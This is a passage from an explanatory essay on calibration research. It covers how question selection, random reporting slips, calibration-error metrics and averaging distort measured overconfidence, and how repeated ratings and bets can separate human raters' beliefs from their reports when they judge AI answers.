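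The choice of questions matters too. Juslin and colleagues reviewed experiments on two-choice general knowledge questions and sorted them by whether they sampled at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world, or selected questions in some other way.

| | Selected questions | Randomly sampled questions |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of participants | 95 | 35 |
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
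| Correct answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

People were equally confident on selected and randomly sampled questions, but got fewer of the selected ones right. Juslin and colleagues favour the explanation that quiz writers like surprising facts, and so include too many questions on which a normally reliable clue suggests the wrong answer. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference in overconfidence. Among question sets on which people got 65% right, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for randomly sampled ones.

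A study of misleading AI answers deliberately selects its material in much the same way. If fluent answers are usually correct, raters who trust fluency may be well calibrated in ordinary use. An experimenter who collects fluent errors will then find these raters overconfident. Those errors do mislead the raters, but their calibration curve is not evidence that they exaggerate their reports or trust chatbots too much in general.

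Some overconfidence probably survives random sampling of questions. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, asked 64 people to compare the populations of randomly paired American cities, and found considerable overconfidence. Harvey (1997) reviewed the research and also concluded that some remained once experimenters had fixed the choice of questions. The hard-easy effect gives little help in finding the cause. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out the mathematical conditions for it and concluded that judges of all types show it in almost all cases.

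### Accurate beliefs, noisy reports

Two lines of research on probability judgments once seemed to contradict each other. People's reports looked too cautious when psychologists averaged them for each event and compared the average with the known correct probability. The reports looked too extreme when psychologists grouped events by reported probability and checked how often the events happened. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found both results in the same data. They then reproduced the pattern with a model in which each report is a true judgment plus random error.

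Suppose a rater judges 600 answers and her credences are perfectly calibrated, but she occasionally slips when reporting them. When her credence is 0.5, she mistakenly reports 90 one time in ten and 10 one time in ten. When it is 0.1 or 0.9, she mistakenly reports 50 one time in five.

| Her credence | Answers | Correct | Reported as 10 | Reported as 50 | Reported as 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
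| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 40 | 320 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

She reports 90 for 120 answers. She really puts 80 of these at 0.9, and 72 of those are correct. The other 40 are slips, and 20 of those are correct. In total 77% are correct, so she looks 13 points overconfident. But her average report for the 100 answers she really puts at 0.9 is only 82, which makes her look 8 points underconfident. Her beliefs are neither overconfident nor underconfident. Harvey objects that researchers who explain overconfidence this way seem to use the word for something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. This is a fair objection to the name, but an experimenter can't tell from the curve which phenomenon produced it.

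Slips also matter for choosing which answers to study. Of the 120 answers that this rater puts at 90, 28 are wrong, and an experimenter might pick those 28 as the ones that misled her most. But in 20 of them, her credence was 0.5 and the 90 was a slip, so her average credence in the 28 is only 0.61. Recalibration would replace each 90 with 77, which is right on average for the 120 answers but still too high for the 28 wrong ones. If the experimenter instead keeps all 300 wrong answers, regardless of rating, the rater's reports are much closer to her credences on average, at 41 and 0.39.

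### What calibration error leaves out

The expected calibration error for this rater is 0.053. Another rater, who never slips, could give the same 600 reports and mean every one of them. She would then really have a credence of 0.9 in 120 answers, of which only 92 are correct. Her expected calibration error would also be 0.053, because the calculation uses only the reports and the answer key, which are the same for both raters.

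On any calibration curve, we can explain every departure from the diagonal as mistaken belief, by supposing that the rater reported sincerely, or as misreporting, by supposing that her credence always matched the frequency. Collecting more answers makes the curve more precise but doesn't help us tell which explanation is right.

A low calibration error can mislead in the opposite way. Ariely and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people learned to tell men's skeletons from women's by a number for bone density, and then estimated the probability that a skeleton was a man's. Each density had a known correct probability, so the researchers could check every estimate. Among the 20 people who were free to use almost any percentage, the average calibration index, a measure similar to expected calibration error, was 0.000. Yet their individual estimates were widely scattered around the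 correct values, which the index hid by averaging within each bin. If raters of AI answers behaved like this, a rater's estimates of 90% could correspond to a probability of 0.9 on average, while any single one corresponded to a quite different probability.

Averaging over raters also changes the curve. Ariely and colleagues show, in theory and in data on general knowledge, that if raters draw on different information, the average of their estimates becomes more underconfident as the number of raters grows. An experimenter who averages ten ratings of each answer before drawing the curve could therefore make overconfident raters look underconfident.

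### Evidence that separates belief from report

Repeated ratings can expose random error. Suppose the rater in the illustration judges the same answers again after forgetting her first reports. The 120 answers she first put at 90 would average 71 the second time, whereas the rater who meant every report would put them at 90 again. The average would fall because most of the original slips would not recur and new slips would lower some of the sincere 90s.

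The city experiment by Ariely and colleagues shows how to make it harder for raters to remember their earlier estimates. Participants judged each pair of cities four times, and the computer alternated between a statement and its reverse, such as "Albuquerque is larger than Cleveland" and "Cleveland is larger than Albuquerque". After the researchers converted all the estimates to the same direction, the four sets had an average pairwise correlation of 0.66, so there was considerable noise. Budescu, Wallsten and Au had already corrected part of the same data for this noise and found that most participants were still overconfident. For AI answers, an experimenter could ask first how likely an answer is to be correct and later how likely it is to be wrong.

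However, repetition separates the stable part of a rater's reports from the random part without showing whether either comes from her credence or from how she reports it. Ariely and colleagues assume that random error arises both when people form an opinion and when they turn it into a number. A rater whose credence wavers will give varying reports even if she states it faithfully each time. And a rater who always reports a credence of 0.7 as 90 will repeat her 90 as reliably as someone whose credence is 0.9.

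Choices with real stakes can reveal that a rater consistently overstates her credence. Suppose a ticket costs 75 cents and pays $1 if the AI's answer is correct. A rater should buy it if her credence is 0.9 and refuse it if her credence is 0.55, even if she has just typed 90. A refusal is weaker evidence than a purchase, because a risk-averse rater might refuse the ticket even at a credence of 0.9. Letting her choose between a bet on the answer and a 75% chance of the same prize removes this problem, but she might still avoid the bet because she dislikes unknown odds.

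An experimenter can also tell raters that only 55% of such answers are correct and ask again. A rater who reported 90 but already believed this has no reason to change her report, while one who believed 0.9 should lower it. But both may copy the number they were given, so it is safer to observe how they bet.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence than any single method, provided they would fail in different ways. If a rater reports 90% confidence, accepts the ticket at 75 cents and prefers a bet on the answer to a lottery with an 85% chance of winning, her credence could be 0.55 only if her reports were exaggerated and her choices were distorted in the same direction. Two versions of a confidence scale are less independent than they look. Juslin and colleagues point out that errors at the ends of a scale from 0 to 100 always look like overconfidence, while on a scale from 50 to 100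 they can also look like underconfidence. If a rater seems overconfident only on the longer scale, noise in her reports is the more likely explanation.

Without such evidence, the experimenter can give only a range. If the rater's credence lies between the frequency and her report, the wrong answer in the opening example shifted her credence by 0.05 to 0.40.
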